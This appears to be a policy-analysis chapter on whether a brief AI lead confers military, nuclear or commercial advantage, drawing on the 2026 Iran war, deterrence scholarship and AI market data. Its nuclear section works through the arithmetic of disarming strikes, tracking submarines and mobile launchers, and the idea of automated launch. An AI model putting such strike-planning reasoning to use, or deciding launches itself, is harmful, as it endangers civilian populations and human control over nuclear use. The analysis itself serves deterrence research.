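The war with Iran lasted 39 days, from 28 February to 8 April 2026. The United States carried out over 13,000 strikes, and Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Scharre (2026) reports that Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven service members. The United States used about half of its Patriot missiles. In June, Iran's government was still in power and still controlled shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

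Scharre concludes that drones and AI are narrowing America's military lead. Cheap drones need no special technology, and the US Army was buying only 50,000 a year while Ukraine built 4 million. Because companies develop and sell AI, other armed forces and armed groups soon get tools like America's. The most important factor is therefore who first puts a technology to good use. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies had overtaken the British by the Second World War.

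A follower could bring an AI model into service before the leader does. Suppose the leader gets a new model today but takes 18 months to field it, while a follower gets an equivalent model six months later and fields it in six months. The follower's army would have its model in service after a year, six months before the leader's. Slow fielding is a problem for the Pentagon, whose Replicator programme aimed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems but produced hundreds.

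The Iranian evidence is stronger on cheap weapons than on AI. Iran used missiles to destroy an early-warning aircraft worth $300 million and hit five tankers, though one drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, according to Wise's *We're in a New Kind of War* (2026). Most drones still depend on a remote pilot or follow a preset route, so Iran's success shows that a country can do a good deal of damage with hardly any AI, not that second-best AI is enough. The United States had also concluded that such drones were effective. *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026) notes that the new American LUCAS attack drone, first used in this war, is based on the Shahed.

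Iran also had an easier aim. It needed to survive and keep the strait closed, while the United States needed to force Iran to change its behaviour. An army with Iran's weapons could not have invaded another country. Scharre still sees some value in a lead. He wants tighter controls on AI chips, because an army needs computing power to use its models widely, and he thinks that stretching a three-month lead to 18 months would give the American military useful time to adapt.

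### Weisiger on intelligence and speed

The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that even a far more capable AI might not win a war quickly. The paper considers AI that makes better and faster decisions than people.

An unpredictable opponent limits how much better decisions can help. Suppose an attacker must take one of two roads and the defender can block only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, however clever its planning. Good planning can find the best gamble, but that gamble can still fail. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 defeated France, but Weisiger points out that the Allies could have surrounded the attackers if they had understood the plan sooner. Against well-prepared defences, attackers suffer heavy losses even on the best route.

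Faster decisions have limits too. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, and few systems survive modern firepower for long. An army therefore has to keep replacing its best equipment, so its factories limit what its AI can do. The Polish think tank OSW (2025) estimated that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500. Even an army that wins its battles can face nuclear retaliation, and winning them doesn't settle who governs afterwards, as the United States learned in Afghanistan and Iraq.

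Weisiger accepts that advanced AI would bring real military benefits and widen the gap between modern armies and backward ones. Weisiger argues only that the first country to have such AI would gain less of an advantage over another advanced army than many people expect. The Iran war came three months later and fits this argument fairly well, although Iran was far weaker than the great powers Weisiger mostly has in mind.

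### The case for better software

In RAND's comparison, higher quality makes each aircraft expensive. Better software can improve quality without making each drone expensive, because once a developer has written it, an army can copy it to a million drones for almost nothing. If two equal forces fight under the square law and one installs an update that makes every drone 10% more effective, that side wins with 30% of its force left. The other side would need about 5% more drones to offset the update. For a country that builds 7 million a year, that is about 340,000 extra drones, nearly seven times what the US Army was buying.

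Software can also help a force fight together. Under the square law, an army that fights in four equal groups, one after another, has a quarter of the strength it would have if they all fought at once. A planning system that brings the groups together therefore quadruples the army's strength without adding a drone. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that AI can cut military decisions from days to minutes and that small staffs using it produce better options faster than large traditional ones. Planning is also where armies use frontier models, so a lag in AI would hurt more here than in guidance.

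Detection could matter even more. In the example of the two roads, an attacker who can see which road the defender has blocked gets through every time. Suppose two forces of 100 identical drones meet, each drone destroys one enemy every 20 minutes, and one side spots the other six minutes early. That side destroys 30 drones before the enemy can reply, then fights 100 against 70 and wins with 71 left. Something similar happened at Midway in 1942, where American codebreakers had learned where the Japanese fleet was heading, and dive bombers fatally damaged three of its four carriers within minutes. The Americans were also lucky that the bombers arrived when few Japanese fighters were in position to stop them. But Japan had no time to adapt and could not replace the carriers quickly.

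The main question is whether a battle like this can decide the whole war, because if it can't, the loser has time to respond. In Ukraine, both sides flew drones by radio until jamming became common, then turned to fibre-optic cables and AI guidance. Both have also hung up nets to catch drones. The Ukrainian military expects battlefield technology to keep changing every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. An army doesn't need to match a new AI feature if it can stop the drones with nets or confuse them with decoys. The advantage from a feature therefore lasts only until the enemy matches or counters it. If matching it takes six months and countering it takes three, the leader has to field something new every three months to stay ahead.

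Swarms could make software more important. Scharre expects thousands of drones to coordinate with each other and react faster than human pilots could. Neither war has yet included a battle between two such swarms, and CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI that helps with parts of an attack but seldom carries out all of it. In a battle between swarms, the better model might control every step from detection to the final strike, and the losing side might be destroyed before it could learn from the battle.

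By one analyst's estimate in Wise's article, the United States and Israel won control of the air within about two days, which was far too fast for Iran to adapt. Iran still survived, and its remaining missiles and drones kept hitting targets across the Gulf for another five weeks.

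## Nuclear deterrence: what a state with weaker AI can still prevent

The United States and Israel could bomb Iran for weeks partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A state with *second-strike capability* can retaliate with nuclear weapons even after absorbing a nuclear attack. It can inflict far more damage than an invasion or a nuclear attack would be worth to any enemy, however good the enemy's AI is. Better AI would change this only if it could remove the state's ability to retaliate.

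### Why a few surviving weapons are enough

Second-strike capability depends on an absolute threshold. A state that can reliably destroy a few of its enemy's cities deters that enemy, even one with many more weapons. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates this with North Korea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to hold off a determined great power. Today North Korea's own nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely, although the United States has thousands more warheads.

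Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that if 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy a country's economy, it matters little that one side has 2,000 and the other 6,000. Robert Jervis developed the idea in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). When each side can destroy the other, the outcome of a crisis depends on which side is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war.

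Fearon compares older conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear ones to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, and a better AI model wouldn't change that.

Some scholars think nuclear superiority still matters. In a 2013 study of 20 crises involving nuclear-armed states, Matthew Kroenig found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. He argues that a leader who expects to lose fewer cities will accept more risk. But the same few countries appear in many of these crises, and the side with more warheads often had other advantages, so the warheads may not explain the result.

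Keir Lieber and Daryl Press question whether the second strike is secure. In 2006 they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and found that it had a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range nuclear weapon. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that they repeated their warning 17 years later. But American presidents haven't acted as if they could disarm Russia. They have kept troops out of the war in Ukraine, largely for fear of escalation.

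A middle position, *damage limitation*, has long been American policy. Its supporters think it is worth being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons even if some survive, because losing two cities is far better than losing 20. If they are right, better AI could make a state's threats more believable without giving it a perfect first strike.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, examined the question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. They describe three ways an attacker could take away a rival's second strike: finding and destroying all the rival's weapons, disabling the command system that orders a launch, or shooting down nearly all the missiles the rival fires back.

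The first way requires very high reliability. If an attacker has an independent probability p of destroying each of n launchers, its chance of destroying them all is p^n. With 20 launchers and a 95% chance against each, that is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one launcher would probably still be able to fire.

| Launchers to destroy | 95% chance against each | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
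| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 13% | 82% |

Missile defence helps the attacker. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, each surviving launcher fires one missile, and interceptors stop 80% of those missiles, then each launcher has only a 1% chance of landing a warhead. With 20 launchers, the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation rises from 36% without interceptors to 82% with them. The attacker still has an 18% chance of losing at least one city.

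The attacker's attempts to destroy each launcher may not be independent. Suppose its tracking method works perfectly 95% of the time and fails completely the other 5%. The attacker then has a 95% chance of destroying all 20 launchers and a 5% chance of destroying none and facing full retaliation. On average one launcher survives, the same as if each attempt had an independent 95% chance of success.

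Small arsenals are much easier to destroy. Britain has four missile submarines and normally keeps at least one at sea, while those in port are easy targets. If only one is at sea, an attacker with a 95% chance of finding and sinking it has about the same chance of disarming Britain. If AI weakens deterrence, countries like Britain would probably be affected before Russia.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

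Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, a modern submarine makes very little noise, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. AI could help by combining weak signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt this would be enough. An attacker would need enormous numbers of drones, and most drones have little endurance. Some would also have to work in waters the rival controls. The rival could jam sensors or play recordings of submarines from underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be disastrous.

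History also suggests that a long lead in tracking may not be enough to disarm a rival. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, the Navy never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) makes the best recent case on the other side. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to spot the wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites to detect even stationary ones at depths down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The radar method works only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. Fearon reports a suggestion that countries worried about their missile submarines being found at sea could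 put them in lakes. Russia could use Lake Baikal, where enemy drones could not follow them.

Trucks that carry missiles are easier to see than submarines, and sorting huge numbers of images is something AI already does well. But a truck keeps moving after a satellite has passed. If it drives at speed v for a time t before the warheads arrive, and each warhead destroys trucks within a radius r, the attacker needs roughly

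(v × t / r)²

warheads to cover everywhere the truck could be. Suppose v is 60 km an hour and r is 3 km. With 30 minutes between the last sighting and the explosion, the attacker needs 100 warheads for one truck. With 10 minutes, it needs 11. (Roads limit where a truck can go, so real numbers could be lower.)

Satellite surveillance is improving fast. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the company Planet has 21 satellites that together photograph a given place about six times a day, and that it plans to increase this to up to 30 times a day. Even 30 evenly spaced passes would leave gaps of 48 minutes, and the attacker has to add the missile's flight time to that. An attacker therefore needs almost continuous coverage, or missiles that can change their target in flight.

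A state with weaker AI can also counter each improvement in tracking cheaply and without frontier AI. A missile truck that drives 50% faster forces the attacker to use 2.25 times as many warheads. Crews can also move at night, hide in tunnels, hang nets over roads or send out decoy trucks. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) concludes that simple changes in how crews operate could easily keep mobile missiles safe, and criticises earlier studies for assuming that crews would make poor use of their launchers.

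AI can also help the side that is hiding, with decoys and false signals, as it can in conventional war. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, expects AI to work as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Geist also doubts that any computer could combine the necessary sensor data, but Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

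### Command systems and missile defence

An attacker could block the order to use nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider hacking the most plausible way for AI to do this, and the hardest to assess. In the tests described earlier, AI models became much better at hacking within months. But nuclear command networks are probably among the best defended in the world, and some have no connection to outside networks. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. An attacker would have to disable nearly everything at once.

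Even then, retaliation might follow. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if it detected signs that an attack had killed the leadership. Hacking might delay a response by hours, but that would help an attacker only if it could destroy the weapons in that time.

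Missile defences must stop warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within half an hour. The defender must also distinguish the warheads from decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help track warheads and recognise decoys, but a rival would try to hide the data needed to train it. A rival could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles, and Fearon thinks a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into an enemy's country.

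### Would superintelligence be different?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. In his account, better sensors would locate the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years, and perhaps even of months, would give complete dominance.

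Aschenbrenner's historical examples don't support the nuclear part of this claim. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the coalition could destroy its army without risking a nuclear strike on a city. He also points out that Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 Iranian missiles and drones in 2024. A defence that stopped 99% of 300 nuclear warheads would still let three through.

The rest of the claim is about future inventions that nobody has specified, which makes it hard to argue against. Fearon therefore asks what even a superintelligence could not do. As in the earlier example of the two roads, it couldn't predict a random choice, so a commander could keep submarines safer by picking their routes at random. It would also need working hardware and people who follow its plans, and thousands of things would have to go right at once.

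Pimpale makes a more specific argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He thinks cost, more than physics, has prevented disarming strikes. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the side building missiles to keep up. But much of the price of aerospace equipment comes from design, testing and paperwork. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could do most of this work for the state with the leading AI. If an interceptor then cost $100,000, stopping a missile would cost less than building one.

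Launch costs have already fallen this far. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of sending a kilogram into low orbit at about $65,000 with the Space Shuttle and $1,500 with SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

Interceptors in orbit circle the whole Earth, however, so most of them would be over the wrong place when a rival launched its missiles. If only one in 50 could reach a missile in time (an assumed figure), the leader would need $5 million of interceptors for each $1 million missile, and the rival would again have the cost advantage.

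Construction time is a bigger problem for Pimpale's argument. Satellites and missile defences take years to build, and a rival can see them being built. If AI cuts the leader's costs tenfold and the follower gets equally good AI eight months later, the follower's costs also fall tenfold, long before the leader has finished building. A lead of a few months would be enough only if AI sped up construction as much as it sped up design.

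Software is the exception. Winter-Levy warns that rivals might barely notice if the United States suddenly got better at analysing data it already collects, so they might not hide their launchers better until it was too late. This is probably the most plausible way for a short lead to threaten a nuclear deterrent, although rivals could add decoys and change their routines as a precaution.

### A strike nobody can rehearse

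Even a leader who believed all this technology worked would have to risk the country's survival on it. To have a 90% chance of destroying 20 launchers, an attacker needs about a 99.5% chance against each. Engineers would need around 600 realistic tests without a failure to be 95% confident of that. The attacker can practise parts of the operation by following foreign launchers in peacetime or hunting its own submarines. But it can't test malware on a rival's command system without risking discovery, and it can't find out in advance how the rival's crews will behave once war seems likely.

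The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, but never used them to disarm or conquer its rival. Its leaders did not expect the public to accept such an attack. Pimpale thinks AI could weaken this restraint by making missiles accurate enough to use much smaller warheads. He estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. A president might find that easier to order, but would still have to consider what the rival's surviving weapons could do.

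The follower can also launch its missiles as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, so the attacker has to destroy them within minutes. Pimpale notes that missiles fired on a low path from nearby submarines could cover 2,000 km in about ten minutes, leaving little time to react. The follower could respond by letting local commanders or a machine decide whether to launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated launch may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz (2026) similarly expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be more willing to use AI in dangerous ways.

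These measures preserve deterrence but make an accidental war more likely. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system might have launched a strike in response. Rendall and colleagues add that states could become quick to fire in a crisis even if their fear of a first strike was unjustified. The leading state's AI could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war even if it didn't enable that state to win one.

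A safer response is to build more launchers. If the leader can destroy 95% of them, a state with 20 keeps one on average and a state with 100 keeps five. Pimpale objects that a follower without good AI may pay more for each launcher than the leader pays to destroy it. But the follower needs only a few survivors, while the leader has to destroy practically every launcher, so the follower can maintain its deterrent for some time despite the higher cost.

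### What nuclear weapons don't protect

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). Others, including Japan and most members of NATO, depend on a promise by the United States to retaliate for them. The remaining countries have neither nuclear weapons nor such a promise, so a rival with better AI and a stronger army could invade them without risking nuclear retaliation.

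A state's nuclear weapons mainly protect its survival, its government and its core territory. A threat to start a nuclear war over something minor isn't believable, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, sent troops into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. In June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to attack Russian airfields. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, but they fought for four days in May 2025 with aircraft, missiles and drones. Fearon expects better AI to help countries take or defend marginal territory, much as better drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

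A nuclear-armed state can also lose trade, allies and access to technology. Sanctions have kept North Korea poor, although they haven't made it give up its weapons. China's arsenal did not stop the United States from restricting sales of AI chips to Chinese companies. Britain's nuclear weapons did not help when it asked for an exemption from the American order that cut it off from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

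## Early leads in the AI market: do customers and standards stay with the first mover?

An early lead in a market sometimes protects a country's trade, because customers may stay with the first successful product even after a rival has made a better one. Economists call this *lock-in*, a state in which the expense and effort of switching from an established product or standard outweigh the benefits. If this happens in AI markets, a company or country that is ahead for a few months could keep its customers for decades.

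### How a worse product can win

The economist Brian Arthur gave the standard explanation in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Each buyer values a technology by its own merit plus a bonus for every earlier buyer, because a widely used technology gets more repairs, improvements and add-ons. A buyer who prefers B on its merits will still choose A once

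A's lead in users > (B's merit − A's merit) / value of each added user

Suppose half the buyers rate technology A at 60 points and technology B at 80, while the other half rate A at 70 and B at 60. Each earlier user of a technology adds 0.2 points to its rating. Buyers who prefer B switch to A when A is more than 20/0.2 = 100 users ahead, and buyers who prefer A switch to B when B is more than 10/0.2 = 50 users ahead. Once either lead passes its limit, every later buyer chooses the leading technology and its lead keeps growing.

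B is the better choice overall, with an average rating of 70 against 65 for A. But A's lead moves up and down at random as buyers arrive, and A has about a 50/(50 + 100), or one in three, chance of reaching its limit first. If it does, the market ends up with the worse product because of the order in which people happened to buy.

Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. His working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) describes how Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, employers bought machines that typists could use, and QWERTY survived long after the jamming problem had gone. Arthur cites a report that the rival Dvorak keyboard is 35% faster.

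The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that August Dvorak had probably been involved in the US Navy tests that favoured his own keyboard, and that a government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists to use it. They argue that clear cases of a market locked in to an inferior product are rare, because anyone who owns a better product can make money by ending the lock-in. In the example, a buyer who prefers B is 10 points better off with A when A leads by 150 users, so B's owner can win that buyer with a discount worth slightly more than 10 points. B's owner has to act early, because the discount must be worth more than 180 points once A leads by 1,000 users.

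Arthur's model leaves this out by assuming that nobody owns either technology or can change its price. It also assumes that each buyer chooses only once. People who pay for AI by the month can switch every month, and AI companies can cut their prices, so the AI market is much harder to lock in than the one Arthur described.

### ChatGPT's early lead

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had the best-known chatbot in the world within weeks. It still does, but its share of use has fallen a long way. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) compiles estimates of web visits to seven leading chatbots:

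| Share of visits | February 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Google's Gemini | 5.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

These figures leave out phone apps and several large Chinese chatbots, such as ByteDance's Doubao. But estimates of app use show a similar fall, with ChatGPT's share dropping from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later, according to Fortune (2026).

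ChatGPT lost market share even though its visits fell only slightly. It had 6.17 billion visits in October 2025 and 6.05 billion a year later, while Gemini and Claude together gained about 2.5 billion. Most existing users seem to have stayed, perhaps out of habit or because ChatGPT had saved their earlier conversations. If the market had been locked in, new users would have chosen ChatGPT too, but the growth went to its competitors.

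This is probably because one person's chatbot hardly improves when a stranger uses it too. In Arthur's formula, that puts the value of each added user close to zero, so the lead needed for lock-in becomes enormous. A large user base does bring in money and data for building better models, but Google already had plenty of both.

Google could also use its older lead in phones and search to promote Gemini. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* points out that ChatGPT's rivals can offer their assistants through search engines, office software and operating systems that people already use. Gemini's rise is therefore partly evidence for lock-in to phones and search engines rather than to chatbots. That advantage has limits, since Gemini's share has fallen every month since June.

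### Businesses buy from several suppliers

Business customers have moved even faster. Ramp, an American company that sells expense-management software, tracks which AI companies its customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in this data in April 2026. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that by October, 44.8% of the businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, but that share had risen by 2.2 percentage points in a month. Ramp's customers include many technology companies, so its data may not represent the whole economy.

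Many of these businesses pay more than one supplier. Only 56.8% paid for any AI in October, so at least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is half of all the businesses that paid for AI. A company that already has both can move work from one to the other without signing a new contract.

In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, calls the cost of switching between the two companies' coding models minimal. Developers can often redirect a program to another model by changing a few lines of code, but they then have to retest it. The products built around a model may do more to keep customers than the model itself. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on its own set of tests, but its staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of Anthropic's coding software.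 Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also accept in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that tests are an imperfect guide to real work.

Prices have fallen, as one would expect if customers can switch providers. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early autumn. Some companies now use cheaper models by default, but customers still pay heavily for quality. The most capable models, such as Claude Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

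Kharazian also estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. Most of these businesses are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital, which can quickly test a new model and switch to it. Even a market leader could therefore lose most of its best customers if it fell six months behind.

### CUDA: a standard that is hard to leave

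Nvidia's position in AI chips looks much more like Arthur's model. In 2007 it released CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for general calculations. CUDA now includes ready-made code for common AI tasks, tools for finding errors and software that lets thousands of chips work together. Every new user has a reason to write more code for CUDA, report faults and train more engineers, which makes it more useful to the next user.

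Companies have written millions of lines of code on top of Nvidia's CUDA software, and The Next Web reports that Amazon once described CUDA in internal documents as a major obstacle to adoption of its own AI chips. The hardest parts to move to other chips are *kernels*, small programs that carry out an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a particular chip. A kernel that runs fast on an Nvidia chip may run slowly or not at all on another company's chip.

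Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on Nvidia computing and could save 20%, or $10 million a year, with a rival's chips. If rewriting its software takes a year and costs $30 million, the company doesn't break even for four years, by which time both sets of chips will be old. It will probably stay with Nvidia even though the alternative is cheaper. (These figures are assumptions.)

Competitors have tried to reduce the rewriting. Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a free set of tools that can in principle work with any chip. In October 2026 Amazon made it easier to run PyTorch programs on its Trainium chips, but Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) notes that the change doesn't help with kernels written for CUDA.

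AI may now be able to do that work. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Mythos Preview had cut the time needed to prepare its software for an AMD chip from as much as 12 months to about three days (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). The model wrote almost all the kernels. In the example above, if the rewriting took a week and cost $1 million, the company would break even in about six weeks.

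The three days covered only one part of the work, the processing of prompts for one model. Anthropic also gains from making Nvidia look replaceable, because it buys so many chips. But it seems to believe its own figures, since, according to SemiAnalysis, it plans to install AMD chips that draw two gigawatts of power.

A company may not need the best model to build an alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software. Jeremy Nixon, the founder of a start-up called Infinity, says his team used coding agents to build CUDA-like software for the chip company d-Matrix in about ten hours. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that coding agents and his company's own programming language make AI software easier to develop. The Chinese news site ifeng, summarising a Business Insider report, also gives two points in Nvidia's favour, which are that somebody still has to check and optimise AI-written code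 and that Nvidia uses coding agents to improve CUDA as well. So CUDA may keep improving even as it becomes easier for customers to switch to something else.

Nvidia has sold some of the fastest chips for years, so its large market share doesn't prove that customers are locked in. If customers turned down a cheaper chip that did the same work, that would be better evidence.

### How Chinese companies got customers

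DeepSeek showed how quickly a follower can attract attention. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked similarly, in January 2025. DeepSeek's share of chatbot visits reached 12.1% in February but had fallen to 6.3% by May. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They exaggerate, since Hangzhou added R1 to its city management system, but curiosity accounted for much of the early use.

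Later Chinese models did better. Alibaba's Qwen models, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produce most of Anthropic's revenue. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for decades, reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year cost about a tenth as much as American ones of similar quality. The discount is sometimes smaller. In AISI's hacking tests, a long run with GLM-5.2 cost more than half as much as one with Claude Opus 4.5. American companies have also cut prices, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, costs $0.50 per million tokens of output.

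Measures of adoption give very different impressions:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Downloads of Qwen models, by spring 2026 | over 700 million |
| Models that other people have built from Qwen | over 180,000 |
| Chinese models among the six most used on OpenRouter, April 2026 | 4 |
| American businesses paying for AI that use platforms offering open models, June 2026 | 5.8% |
| Share of those businesses that also pay OpenAI or Anthropic | 96.4% |

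The last two figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and the others from Graylin. Downloads are free, and an automated system may download the same model many times, so 700 million downloads could mean far fewer users. Ramp's figure could be too high, because the platforms also offer closed models, or too low, because it excludes companies that run open models on their own machines.

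Ramp's data also misses Chinese models inside American products. The coding company Cursor presented Composer 2 as its own model, but had built it from Kimi K2.5. Cursor's customers were using a Chinese model without knowing it, and would have appeared in the data as customers of an American company.

The businesses on these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that paid for AI. They seem to use cheap models for additional work, or for the simpler parts of a job, and a leading American model for the rest. Chinese companies face little foreign competition at home, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. Doubao has more than 100 million daily users. In Russia, DeepSeek received 32.1% of visits to the seven chatbots in September.

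Wide use of an open-weight model gives its maker less power than wide use of a closed one. Moonshot can't cut off a company that has downloaded its Kimi model, and may earn nothing from that company. But Moonshot still gains influence over defaults, such as which tools work well with its models and which political questions the models avoid.

### Copying the leader, and attempts to stop it

Followers catch up quickly partly because the leader has already shown what works. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model in each. Open models took about 8.5 months to catch up in reasoning and 4.8 months in agents, where Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the lag has halved with each era, though three eras are too few to establish a trend and the result depends on which models they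 count as first.

Published methods are one reason. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 in enough detail for others to repeat it. The model writes a group of answers to a problem that a computer can check, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. People don't have to write example answers, so anyone with enough computing power and checkable problems can use the method.

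Distillation is quicker still, because a follower that trains on the leader's answers can learn a good solution without repeating the thousands of failed attempts the leader may have needed to find it. In DeepSeek's own experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that learned by trial and error.

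In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens and tokens cost $15 per million, the exchanges would have cost about $480,000, far less than training a frontier model.

Graylin replies that American companies distil each other's models too, and that nobody can see whether they distil Chinese models, because they can run those on their own computers. He also points out that more than 40% of the world's AI papers come from researchers in China. That share shows that Chinese companies could make progress without copying, but not how much of their recent progress came from copying.

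American companies have responded by looking for suspicious patterns of use, closing accounts and hiding their models' full reasoning. These measures make copying harder, but a determined company can open new accounts or buy access through intermediaries. The surest defence against distillation is not to release a model, but this also prevents its developer from selling it to the public, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

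So far the public evidence doesn't show that the measures have lengthened the lag. Ahmed forecast a lag of up to nine months, assuming the measures would work, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about four months behind in AISI's December hacking tests. Moonshot may have collected its training data before the measures took full effect, so 2027 models will be a better test.

### Selling everything together, or giving the model away

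The American and Chinese governments are now trying to turn these products into international standards. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, data centres, models, security and applications. A foreign government that buys the whole package will train its engineers on it and build its services around it, so switching to another supplier will be harder than if it had rented only a model.

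This explains why some American officials support selling advanced chips to China. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, one argument was that Chinese companies would keep using American technology. The Chinese government apparently saw that dependence as a danger. It made companies ask for approval before buying the chips, and Graylin reports that none had been sold by the spring.

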